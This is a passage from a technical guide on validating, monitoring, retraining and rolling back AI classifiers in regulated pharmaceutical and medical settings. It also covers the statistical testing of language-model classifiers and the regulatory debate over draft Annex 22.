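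### Moving the threshold

Before changing a threshold, the organisers should look at the scores of the cases that the model missed. Suppose the model rates a complaint high if it scores 0.50 or above. If seven of the nine missed pen complaints scored between 0.40 and 0.50, lowering the threshold for pens to 0.40 would catch 58 of 60 instead of 51, but would also cause more false alarms. If all nine scored below 0.10, like the harmless complaints, no useful threshold exists.

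Rotalinti and colleagues describe how covariate drift can change how many patients exceed a treatment threshold without changing how the model ranks them. A new threshold may then be enough, as it largely was for the Scottish mammography system after the scanner update.

A classifier can also need a new threshold after retraining. *Validating the early phototherapy prediction tool across cohorts* tested a model that predicts which newborns with jaundice will need light treatment. In a new population of 1,109 patients, the unchanged model identified 61 of the 154 who needed the treatment. For the retrained model, a threshold between 0.2 and 0.3 gave a good balance, compared with 0.38 in the original study. A hospital that retrained such a model but kept the old threshold could lose part of the benefit of retraining.

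### What a rollback can repair

Rolling back to an earlier version of the model removes the cause of worse results only if the new version caused them. It would not fix the complaints classifier, because the earlier version was not trained on any pen complaints either and would also miss serious ones. At the hospital that changed its model and took on a new clinic in the same month, a rollback would fix only part of the problem. It would raise agreement on the new clinic's cases from 78% to 85%, still ten points below the old version's agreement on the earlier cases.

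For a new product class, the fallback is the manual process. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* makes a similar point about medicine, where a drug safety alert can invalidate past practice overnight and leave no relevant earlier data for retraining. People can rewrite a rule-based system by hand in that situation. A firm can similarly add a temporary rule to the software around its classifier, such as one that treats every complaint about an exposed needle as high risk.

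A quality team that has approved the model's ratings for three years may be slow and inconsistent when it has to rate complaints without the model, so the firm should keep some staff in practice at manual rating.

To be able to roll back, the firm has to keep the old model together with its threshold and the software that prepares its inputs, because nobody has tested the old model with new image processing. Before rolling back, the organisers should run the old model on the anchor set to confirm that it gives the same outputs as before, and then on some fresh cases, since its approval may predate several product launches. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends a rollback plan for every update.

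Detailed public accounts of rollbacks are hard to find. Restrictions and threshold changes are better documented. Bhandari describes a restriction in Pharmaceutical Online, and the two British mammography evaluations include threshold changes.

### Speed, size, cause and impact

The MHRA's expert group proposes assessing drift by its velocity, magnitude, cause and impact. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest that abrupt drift might appear within days or weeks and gradual drift over perhaps five to ten years. Magnitude can mean a loss of performance or the number of patients whose treatment would change. Impact includes harm to patients, legal duties, fairness and extra work.

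The group's diagram has a warning threshold and a higher action threshold. The group sets no numbers for them because how much error is tolerable depends on the use. A screening service may accept more false positives, while a small rise in false negatives could be dangerous in a system that decides which patients doctors see first.

The scheme gives different answers for the pen and for a slow decline across all products:

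| | Sudden failure on the pen | Slow decline across all classes |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Within weeks of the launch | Half a percentage point a quarter |
| Size | Sensitivity of 85% instead of 95% in one class | Overall agreement down from 96% to 94% in a year |
| Cause | A product missing from the training data | Unclear at first |
| Impact | Serious complaints may go uninvestigated | More errors of every kind, most of them minor |
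| Response | Manual rating at once, retraining later | More frequent tests, a search for the cause, planned retraining |

The firm should set its thresholds by subgroup, because the pen failure lowers overall agreement by only about half a point. It also has to decide how much evidence it needs before acting. Rating one class manually costs little and is easy to reverse, so agreement on 51 out of 60 is enough to justify it, even though the confidence interval reaches 93%. Retraining or suspending the whole model costs far more and should require stronger evidence.

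For the slow decline, the rate of decline helps set the warning threshold. Suppose the firm must act before agreement falls below 92%, and needs 15 months to find the cause, retrain and get approval. At half a point a quarter, agreement falls 2.5 points in 15 months, so the warning threshold should be 94.5%. The firm would need a cumulative chart over several rounds to detect a decline this small.

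In the group's diagram, each intervention returns the drift to zero. Real repairs seldom remove all of the drift, so a repaired model needs a new test before anyone resets the chart.

Published advice differs on how much the cause of a drift matters. Rotalinti and colleagues expect a sudden, large drift after a new policy or guideline to lead to a model update whatever its root cause. *High Time for Pathology AI* treats retraining as an option only after a root-cause investigation. Investigating before retraining is safer. For example, if a lamp in a vial inspection machine has dimmed, a model retrained on the dark images might fail again once somebody replaces the lamp. Restricting or suspending the classifier doesn't carry this risk, so either can come before the investigation.

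### Retraining and comparing the versions

If the organisers decide to retrain the model for the pen, the work could run as follows:

1. Experts label pen complaints without seeing the model's ratings. The training cases need to include ordinary complaints as well as the missed serious ones. Otherwise the model may learn that the word "pen" means high risk.
2. The organisers set aside test cases before the developers receive anything. The 60 high-risk complaints that revealed the failure can go into training, which means that the comparison needs 60 others. If one pen complaint in 20 is high-risk, about 100 arrive each quarter, and the firm can collect these in less than two months.
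3. The developers retrain the model on the old and new data together and choose a threshold on cases outside the test set.
4. The organisers run the old and new versions on the same test cases, first for the pen and then for the older products.
5. The firm assesses and approves the new version under change control.
6. It releases the version in stages.

McNemar's test is designed for the fourth step, because it compares two versions on identical cases. It ignores every case on which both versions are right or both are wrong. Suppose the 60 new high-risk pen complaints give this result:

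| | New version catches it | New version misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Old version catches it | 49 | 1 |
| Old version misses it | 8 | 2 |

The old version catches 50 and the new one 57. Let $b$ be the number that only the old version catches, here one, and $c$ the number that only the new version catches, here eight. If the versions were equally good, each of these nine cases would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a coin. The probability of a split at least this uneven is

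$$p=2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac12\right)^{b+c}=2\times\frac{1+9}{512}\approx 3.9\%.$$

So the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. If the organisers had treated 50 out of 60 and 57 out of 60 as results from two separate samples, the probability would have been about 7.5%, and they might have rejected a useful update.

The older products need a different question, because a large $p$ is no proof that they haven't worsened. Suppose that on 400 of these complaints, only the old version is right on ten and only the new version on six. McNemar's test gives $p=45\%$. The loss of agreement is one percentage point, with an approximate 95% interval of

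$$\frac{b-c}{n}\pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n},$$

which runs from a gain of 1.0 point to a loss of 3.0. If the firm had decided beforehand to tolerate a loss of no more than two points, 400 cases would be too few to approve the update. With the same proportions in 2,000 complaints, the interval would run from a loss of 0.1 to a loss of 1.9, and the update would pass.

The firm can compare the two versions on 2,000 complaints without asking experts to decide every one. When both versions give a complaint the same rating, they are both right or both wrong, so that complaint can't affect the difference between them. If they disagree on 100 complaints, the experts need to decide only those 100, without knowing which version gave which rating. Because this method measures only the difference between the versions, it can't reveal serious complaints that both miss. The firm still needs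 ordinary challenge cases to judge how good the new version is.

For the release, the firm can first run the new version without showing anyone its ratings. Staff are still rating pen complaints by hand, so the firm can compare the new version with their independent decisions without extra work. The firm can then use the new version at one site before extending it to the others. A month at one site will bring too few serious complaints to measure sensitivity, but it can expose gross faults such as swapped labels.

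The released software may also differ from the version that passed the test. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes a Scottish health service model that developers built inside a secure data environment. They couldn't take the trained model out because it might have leaked patient information, so they retrained it elsewhere and checked that the new model's ranking and calibration matched the original's. A firm in a similar position should repeat its acceptance test on the copy that people will use. It also needs to record new reference outputs for the anchor set, because the old ones no longer apply after retraining.

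### When retraining helps

Two hospital simulations suggest that regular retraining brings a modest gain. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* trained a model on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 and ran it on the following six years:

| | Never retrained | Every half-year | Every quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
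| Accuracy | 83.0% | 85.9% | 85.7% |

Quarterly retraining was no better than half-yearly retraining. Without retraining, the model still ranked patients at least as well as it had in the training years, when its AUROC was 0.860, but it became worse at estimating how many patients the hospital would admit. Its average daily error in predicting the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42.

*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* reported a Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, of 0.113 with weekly retraining and 0.123 with none. Without retraining, the model's average predictions also moved further from the true admission rates. Recalibration might have corrected some of this without a new model.

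Hospitals learn within hours whether a patient was admitted, so they get labels for these models almost free. A firm that needs an expert panel pays much more. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) therefore weighs the cost of retraining against the cost of future errors, instead of treating every detected shift as a reason to retrain. Suppose the pen update would cost €60,000 and manual rating costs €16,500 a quarter. The update would pay for itself in about 11 months, so a firm that planned to withdraw the pen in half a year would do better to keep rating by hand.

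The evidence is still limited. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* argues that academic medicine has no systematic science of retraining. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues in which 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets degraded over time, but cautions that this figure does not estimate how many pathology tools will degrade.

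### When retraining does harm

Retraining can make a model worse if its outputs have shaped the new labels. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a model feedback loop and notes that the effects may appear only after the model has been in use for some time. If Bhandari's client had retrained its deviation tool on the ratings that the quality team had approved, the model would have received months of misleading evidence that packaging deviations are never high risk.

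*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) measured the effect of retraining models on data they had labelled, using a large set of small images. Over 90 rounds, the training set grew from 50,000 images to 500,000, with models labelling either half or four-fifths of the new images. The models increasingly over-predicted "dog", and this bias grew faster when they labelled the larger share. Yet average accuracy rose because the training sets were larger, by 2.4% when models labelled half of the new images and by 1.6% when they labelled four-fifths. An organisation that checked only average accuracy would have missed the growing bias and approved the updates.

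Blinded expert labels avoid this loop as long as the sample includes cases the model passed. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests, for instance, that radiologists could read a random sample of the images the AI called normal.

A second feedback loop arises when treatment prompted by a warning changes the recorded outcome. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that warns of a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Suppose it flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would have such a fall without treatment, and treatment prevents half of these falls. The records then contain only 30 falls, so the share of correct warnings seems to have dropped from 60% to 30%. If developers retrain the model on these records, it will rate such patients as fairly safe. It may then stop warning about them, and doctors may stop treating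 them in time.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulated this with a published model based on health records. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the measured AUROC dropped significantly, although the model's true ability to predict had not changed. Such a drop could mislead a hospital into updating or abandoning a good model. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* concludes that developers still need methods to separate this effect from real drift. Researchers developing the new version of the Scottish admission tool faced the same difficulty, because family doctors could already see and act on the old version's scores.

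Keeping the older data is one partial remedy. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* describes research on such loops that found retraining on the full history more robust than updating on recent data alone. If the correct answers have changed, recent data alone is the better choice unless experts first revise the older labels.

Classifiers that rate deviations or complaints are less exposed to this second loop, as long as experts judge the facts in the report. If a firm instead defined "high risk" by what happened afterwards, the loop would occur, because a high rating leads to corrective action, which may prevent the harm.

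### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, the FDA reviews a manufacturer's predetermined change control plan along with the medical device, and the manufacturer can then carry out the planned changes without a new submission for each. The current edition of the guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Like the edition of December 2024, it calls for three parts, which the earlier edition describes in detail:

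- The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It also states how often updates will come and whether they apply to every device or only to some sites.
- The modification protocol covers the handling of data, the retraining, the tests with acceptance criteria fixed in advance, and the procedure for releasing the update and informing users.
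- The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

One example is the plan for SleepStageML, Beacon's software for classifying sleep stages. According to Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?*, Beacon may improve performance by changing the model, the processing before and after it, and the signal quality check.

Under the 2024 text, suitable changes include retraining on new data from the same intended population and supporting new makes, models or software versions of imaging equipment. A well-prepared plan could therefore cover the kind of scanner update that tripled Mia's recall rate. The device must stay within its intended use. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, software checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. The manufacturer may follow its plan to retrain the software to find more of them and to support new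 X-ray machines. If the manufacturer also trains the software to find collapsed lungs, it needs a new submission, however well the new function works.

In another example, a manufacturer retrains a model for ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. The FDA then requires a new submission. Manufacturers should therefore carefully describe the expert panel in the plan, including what happens if an expert leaves. A significant change that departs from the plan can make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction.

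If an update misses its acceptance criteria, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the update. The manufacturer may test again only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Without this rule, it could repeat the test until the update passed by chance.

The manufacturer also compares each new version with both the original device and the latest version. The comparison with the original keeps small losses from adding up unnoticed over several updates. If the permitted loss is two points and each of five updates loses one, every update would pass a comparison with its predecessor alone, but the fifth version would be five points worse than the device the FDA approved.

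The guidance includes a question about whether the manufacturer has criteria or a plan for returning to an earlier version, but it doesn't prescribe any. Draft Annex 22 has no equivalent of advance approval. A drug manufacturer could still use the three parts as a template for its own change requests, and set the tests and acceptance criteria before the developers have a new version to defend.

### Reviewing past decisions

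A restriction protects future cases but doesn't correct earlier errors. When Bhandari's client tightened its change control, packaging deviations that the quality team had already approved as medium or low kept those ratings unless somebody reopened them.

The review can stop at the last passed test only if that test could have detected the problem. If no earlier challenge set included the pen, the review has to go back to the product's launch, unless monitoring records narrow the period.

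The most urgent cases are those where a wrong rating led to no action. For the pen, these are the complaints the model rated low, then those it rated medium. Ratings that were too high have mostly wasted time, though in a hospital they may also have led to unnecessary tests or treatment.

Rerunning old cases on the repaired model can speed up the search for past errors. Suppose the old version rated 1,810 pen complaints medium or low, and 15 of them deserved a high rating. If the new version rates 80 of the 1,810 high, including 12 of the 15, people can find those 12 by reading 80 complaints. The other three are among the remaining 1,730. The firm could check a random 300 of these, but even if it found no errors, as many as 15 could plausibly remain in the rest. Reading all 1,810 takes about 300 hours, which is reasonable if a missed complaint could mean patients are still using a faulty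 pen.

In its 2024 text, FDA asks manufacturers whether they will rerun available patient data on an updated model and whether they plan to tell people about clinically meaningful differences. These questions are prompts for writing a plan and don't create a general duty to review past results.

When reviewers change a rating, they should keep the original beside it, with the date and model version, so that an inspector can reconstruct what staff knew at the time. A rating made after seeing the new version's answer is enough to reopen an investigation, but it should not be used as a reference decision in the next round.

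## Testing language-model classifiers and models that a supplier can change

Rerunning an anchor set is informative because a locked model always gives the same output for the same input. A large language model may give different outputs. Developers train these models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, on huge amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. A firm can use one as a classifier by writing an instruction, called a prompt, such as "Rate this complaint as high, medium or low risk", and reading the label from the answer.

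The model calculates a probability for each possible next fragment, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "high" has a probability of 60% and "medium" 40%, the same complaint can get different ratings on two runs. Many services have a setting called temperature that controls this randomness. At zero, the software always picks the most probable fragment, which removes most of the variation. Some variation can remain when a supplier hosts the model, because the supplier's computers process many customers' requests together and tiny rounding differences can change which of two almost equally probable fragments ranks first.

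The classifier also consists of more than the model, and a change to any part can change the labels:

| Part | What to record | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier's full version name | The supplier updates or retires it |
| Settings | Temperature and all other options | A default value changes |
| Prompt | The exact text, with any examples | Someone rewords a sentence |
| Retrieved documents | A copy of the collection on the test date | New records enter the archive |
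| Surrounding software | The version that prepares inputs and reads labels | An update can no longer read the answer "moderate" |
| Supplier's own instructions and filters | Whatever the supplier will disclose | The supplier edits them, perhaps without notice |

Retrieved documents are an easily overlooked source of change. If a tool adds the ten most similar past deviations to the prompt, each newly approved deviation can affect later ratings, even if the model stays the same. If Bhandari's client had used such a tool, the packaging deviations that its quality team wrongly approved as low would have become examples for rating later ones. The organisers should test with a dated copy of the archive, and test again when the firm updates that copy.

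### Why one run is not enough

Suppose a firm uses a language model to rate complaints, and the organisers run 60 complaints that experts rated high through it three times each:

| Runs that rated the complaint high | Complaints |
|---|---|
| All three | 45 |
| Two | 6 |
| One | 6 |
| None | 3 |

Twelve of the 60 complaints, one in five, changed rating between runs. The three runs caught 51, 52 and 50 complaints, a sensitivity of about 85%, so the model would look stable from the totals alone. At least one later run caught six of the nine complaints that the first run missed, and at least one missed six of the 51 that it caught.

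The two kinds of error need different remedies. The three complaints that the model always misses point to a gap in the prompt or the model. The firm could catch the other 12 by running every complaint three times and treating it as high risk if any run rates it high. This would raise sensitivity to 95% but also produce more false alarms. Suppose a single run wrongly rates 17 of 240 less serious complaints high, and 30 of them get at least one high rating in three runs. Specificity then falls from 93% to 87.5%. The organisers have to test the rule that the firm uses, because the score of a three-run rule is a poor guide to how a tool that runs once will perform.

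Repeated runs also don't count as new cases. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model catches complaint $i$, the variance of the estimated sensitivity with $n$ complaints and $K$ runs each is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{cases}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}}{K}\right).$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{cases}}$ is the variance of the $p_i$, and $\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$. A complaint caught $k$ times contributes $k(K-k)/(K(K-1))$ to the estimate of $\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}$. This is one third for each of the 12 unstable complaints and zero for the others, so $\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}$ is about 0.067. The variance between cases is about 0.062, so roughly half the uncertainty of a single-run test comes from variation between runs.

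| Test | Standard error of sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 60 complaints, one run | 4.6 points |
| 60 complaints, three runs | 3.8 points |
| 60 complaints, unlimited runs | 3.2 points |
| 180 different complaints, one run | 2.7 points |

An analyst who treated the 180 outputs as 180 separate complaints would report the last figure instead of 3.8 points. New complaints improve the estimate more than extra runs do, but extra runs take no expert time.

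Running a challenge set three times can show that it contains unstable cases, but can't show that any particular case is stable. If the model gives the less likely label for a case one time in ten, three runs will all agree 73% of the time, and ten runs will all agree 35% of the time. Ten runs are worth the small cost for cases where a wrong label could injure someone.

### When the supplier changes the model

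A firm can often request a dated version of a hosted model instead of the newest one. This prevents some unexpected changes, but Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that a supplier may still change its hidden instructions, safety filters or infrastructure. A change control procedure is of little use for changes that the firm can't see.

Clause 10.2 of draft Annex 22 calls for effective measures to detect unauthorised changes to a tested model. PIC/S wrote the clause for models that would be in the annex's scope, but scheduled anchor runs are a sensible way to meet the same need for a hosted language model. They need no new expert decisions, so a firm can run them weekly.

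The organisers can no longer treat every changed label as a sign of a fault, so they need to know how much the labels vary when nothing has changed. Suppose they run 200 anchor cases nine times each at acceptance, spread over several days to include ordinary variation in the supplier's computers, and nine times again each week. One case got "high" in all nine original runs and now gets it in none. Even if each rating had been a coin toss, the chance of nine identical ratings followed by nine opposite ones is

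$$2\times\left(\frac12\right)^{18},$$

or about one in 131,000. For 200 cases, the chance of seeing this anywhere is below 0.2%, so a single complete reversal is good evidence of a change.

A smaller shift can spread over many cases without reversing any of them. To detect it, the organisers count the cases whose majority label has changed. They then pool the 18 ratings for each case, deal them at random into two groups of nine, and count again. They repeat this shuffle 1,000 times to estimate how many changes chance alone would produce. If the real count is higher than in 95% of the shuffles, the system has probably changed. With weekly tests, chance alone would produce two or three such alarms a year, so the organisers should check each alarm with another set of runs.

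A change in the outputs may be an improvement, which the organisers can establish only with expert decisions on fresh cases.

Before an announced change, the firm can run the old and new versions side by side, but it cannot return to the old version once the supplier retires it. If a test round takes three months from collecting the cases to approving the result, and the supplier gives one month's notice, the firm will have to rate complaints by hand for two months. It should therefore negotiate the notice period before it starts using the model.

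A supplier may also refuse to cooperate. McGhee (2026), in *Innovation and Regulation*, summarises a talk by Alstrup, the Danish inspector, about a clinical trial inspection at a large pharmaceutical company. The company had relied on a cloud supplier's assurances and never validated a critical system. The supplier then refused to deal with the auditors, and a product's approval was delayed by four months. The system wasn't described as AI, but a firm that depends on a hosted language model could face the same problem.

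### The dispute over generative models in manufacturing

Draft Annex 22 covers only locked models with repeatable outputs, so PIC/S concludes that firms should not use generative AI or large language models in critical applications. Firms may use these models in other work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking the outputs.

The draft's exclusion is broader than its reasoning justifies. A firm that runs its own frozen copy of a language model, with the temperature at zero and unchanged hardware and software, can get identical outputs for identical inputs, but the draft would still exclude that model. The classifier that underrated packaging deviations could have made the same errors even if its outputs had been perfectly repeatable.

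Alstrup gave other reasons in his talk. According to McGhee's summary, which no regulator has vetted, Alstrup was concerned that language models confidently present false information and that their training leads them to answer when they should express uncertainty. A model restricted to three labels can invent less, but it can still choose the wrong label and support it with a fact that isn't in the report, which could persuade a hurried reviewer.

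The drafting group was considering whether to keep the ban, allow these models with human review, or allow them with technical safeguards. Alstrup doubted that people can review large volumes of output effectively, because they become less vigilant when the outputs are usually right. The group was also considering whether to define "critical" by high impact and low detectability, a definition that fits the packaging errors well.

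Klimas, in *Validating Artificial Intelligence with Probabilistic Output in a Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP)*, replies that human inspectors also vary, both from one another and from day to day. Manufacturers accept this variation as long as inspectors requalify periodically. He wants manufacturers to hold language models to the same statistical standard and to keep conventional validation for the surrounding software. He would accept excluding language models from irreversible batch-release decisions and from autonomous controls that have no independent check.

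His comparison works well for run-to-run variation, since repeated runs of the 60 complaints serve the same purpose as repeated inspections in Knapp's procedure. It works less well for errors that many decisions share. If two inspectors each miss 10% of defects independently, both will miss the same defect only 1% of the time. Rerunning a model doesn't catch the complaints it always misses, and the model will miss similar complaints at every site that uses it. Klimas concedes that AI failures can be more abrupt and systemic than human ones. A supplier can also replace a model overnight, whereas a qualified inspector stays the same person until the next requalification.

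Drapeau, who has long experience of testing sterile processes, agrees that variability alone is no reason for a ban. He finds it harder to reconcile language models with four of the draft's other controls:

- A firm can't inspect the training data, so it may be unable to prove that the test cases were absent from them.
- A model's explanation of its answer is more generated text and may not describe how it reached the answer.
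- A high probability for a word doesn't mean that the statement is true, so the model may fail to flag its own uncertainty.
- The supplier may control whether the model stays unchanged.

Test cases are less likely to be in the model's training data in a challenge test than in an acceptance test on old records, because a deviation that happened last week can't be in the training data of a version released last year. The firm still has to watch for near-copies of older incidents, and its contract should prevent the supplier from training later versions on the test cases. Otherwise the anchor set may gradually become part of the training data.

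Drapeau proposes qualifying the reviewer and the model together. A person would be qualified for one system, one version and one task, and a material update by the supplier would reopen that qualification. He suggests testing whether reviewers under realistic time pressure can detect particular faults, such as an invented reference, an altered fact or an unsupported claim about a cause. This test is more useful than a certificate of general AI training, but reviewers who look at one plausible rating at a time could pass it and still miss a pattern across a whole site.

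In the United States, FDA has insisted on human review of AI output but hasn't banned the technology. In April 2026, it issued a warning letter to a manufacturer that had used AI to write specifications, procedures and production records. According to National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026), the agency wrote that an authorised person from the quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. Read literally, this covers every rating that such an agent proposes. The letter doesn't settle whether a well-validated tool could justify lighter review, a question raised in the article, so a manufacturer shouldn't assume that good challenge results allow it to skip the review.

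Both sides of the dispute rely mostly on argument. Klimas and Drapeau give no error rates for language models that rate deviations or code side effects, and McGhee's summary doesn't name the research on tired reviewers. Before relying on someone else's accuracy figure, a manufacturer should check the model version, the prompt, the number of runs per case, the dates of the cases and whether the experts worked blind. If the supplier has since retired that version, the figure describes a system the manufacturer can no longer use.

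### What came of EMA's workshop

A month before the workshop, O'Connell (2026) interviewed Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' working group, in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*. Cuddy said the drafters had to decide whether the text could move from distinguishing between deterministic and probabilistic models to addressing a model's effect on patients and product quality, and ways to reduce the risk.

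Experts presented their views in an open session on 30 June 2026, and the drafting group reviewed them in private on 1 July. The questions on the workshop page, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, covered much more than run-to-run variation. EMA asked how safeguards could stay effective when a model is updated, how manufacturers could track changes made by cloud suppliers, and whether some critical decisions should remain off limits whatever the safeguards. It also asked for evidence that safeguards work, including validation data, stress tests and failure analyses.

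EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned all six topics to speakers from industry and professional associations. Industry had already asked for looser rules in February, so these speakers were not a neutral sample, though EMA asked them to present where the experts disagreed as well as where they agreed.

The workshop has produced no public decision to lift the exclusion. EMA said it expected a report with the experts' input. Drapeau found no final annex as of 11 August, but he interprets the workshop as a sign that regulators are reconsidering the ban. Publication has slipped to early 2027, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a meeting on 16 June. Until then, a manufacturer that used a language model for a critical classification would go against the only published draft.

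### Can a second language model replace the experts?

The draft annex advises organisers not to score the classifier against a second language model's labels, though such a model could label thousands of cases overnight. Errors that the two models share can inflate the score, just as errors shared with an expert panel can. The models may share errors because they learned from much of the same text, or because a firm gave them the same prompt, rules and incomplete incident report.

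Suppose experts decide 300 random complaints as high or not high, without seeing either model's answer, and the organisers compare both models with them:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 261 | 9 | 270 |
| Classifier wrong | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Total | 270 | 30 | 300 |

Each model is right 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about three complaints, but both are wrong on 21. The models agree on 94% of the complaints, so an organisation that used the second model as its reference would overstate the classifier's accuracy by four points. More seriously, comparison with the second model would reveal only nine of the classifier's 30 errors. With independent errors, it would reveal about 27, even though the models would agree on only 82% of complaints, so high agreement between models is poor evidence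 that either is right.

As with a human reference, only an expert check of the cases where the classifier and the second model agree can reveal the errors they share. Running the second model several times and taking a majority vote removes some random variation but leaves the errors the model makes every time. A second model from another supplier may share fewer errors with the classifier, but the firm has to measure this on its own cases. The firm should never give the second model the classifier's explanation, for the same reason that it shouldn't show it to experts. The second model also needs its own fixed version and anchor set. Otherwise, a supplier's update to that model could look like a decline in the classifier.

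Even a language model that only breaks ties between two experts decides the hardest cases. Suppose the experts disagree on 10% of complaints. If a third expert would agree with the classifier on half of these and the language model agrees with it on 90%, using the language model instead of the third expert raises the classifier's score by four percentage points, although the classifier's ratings are no more accurate.

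A second model can still help the organisers choose which cases to send to experts, or reduce the number of expert decisions needed through prediction-powered inference. The size of the reduction depends on how much the two models' errors overlap. In the table, disagreement between the models is only weakly correlated with the classifier's errors, so the reduction is about 11%, based on the formula $1-\rho^2$. It would be about 39% if the second model had the same 90% accuracy but made independent errors.
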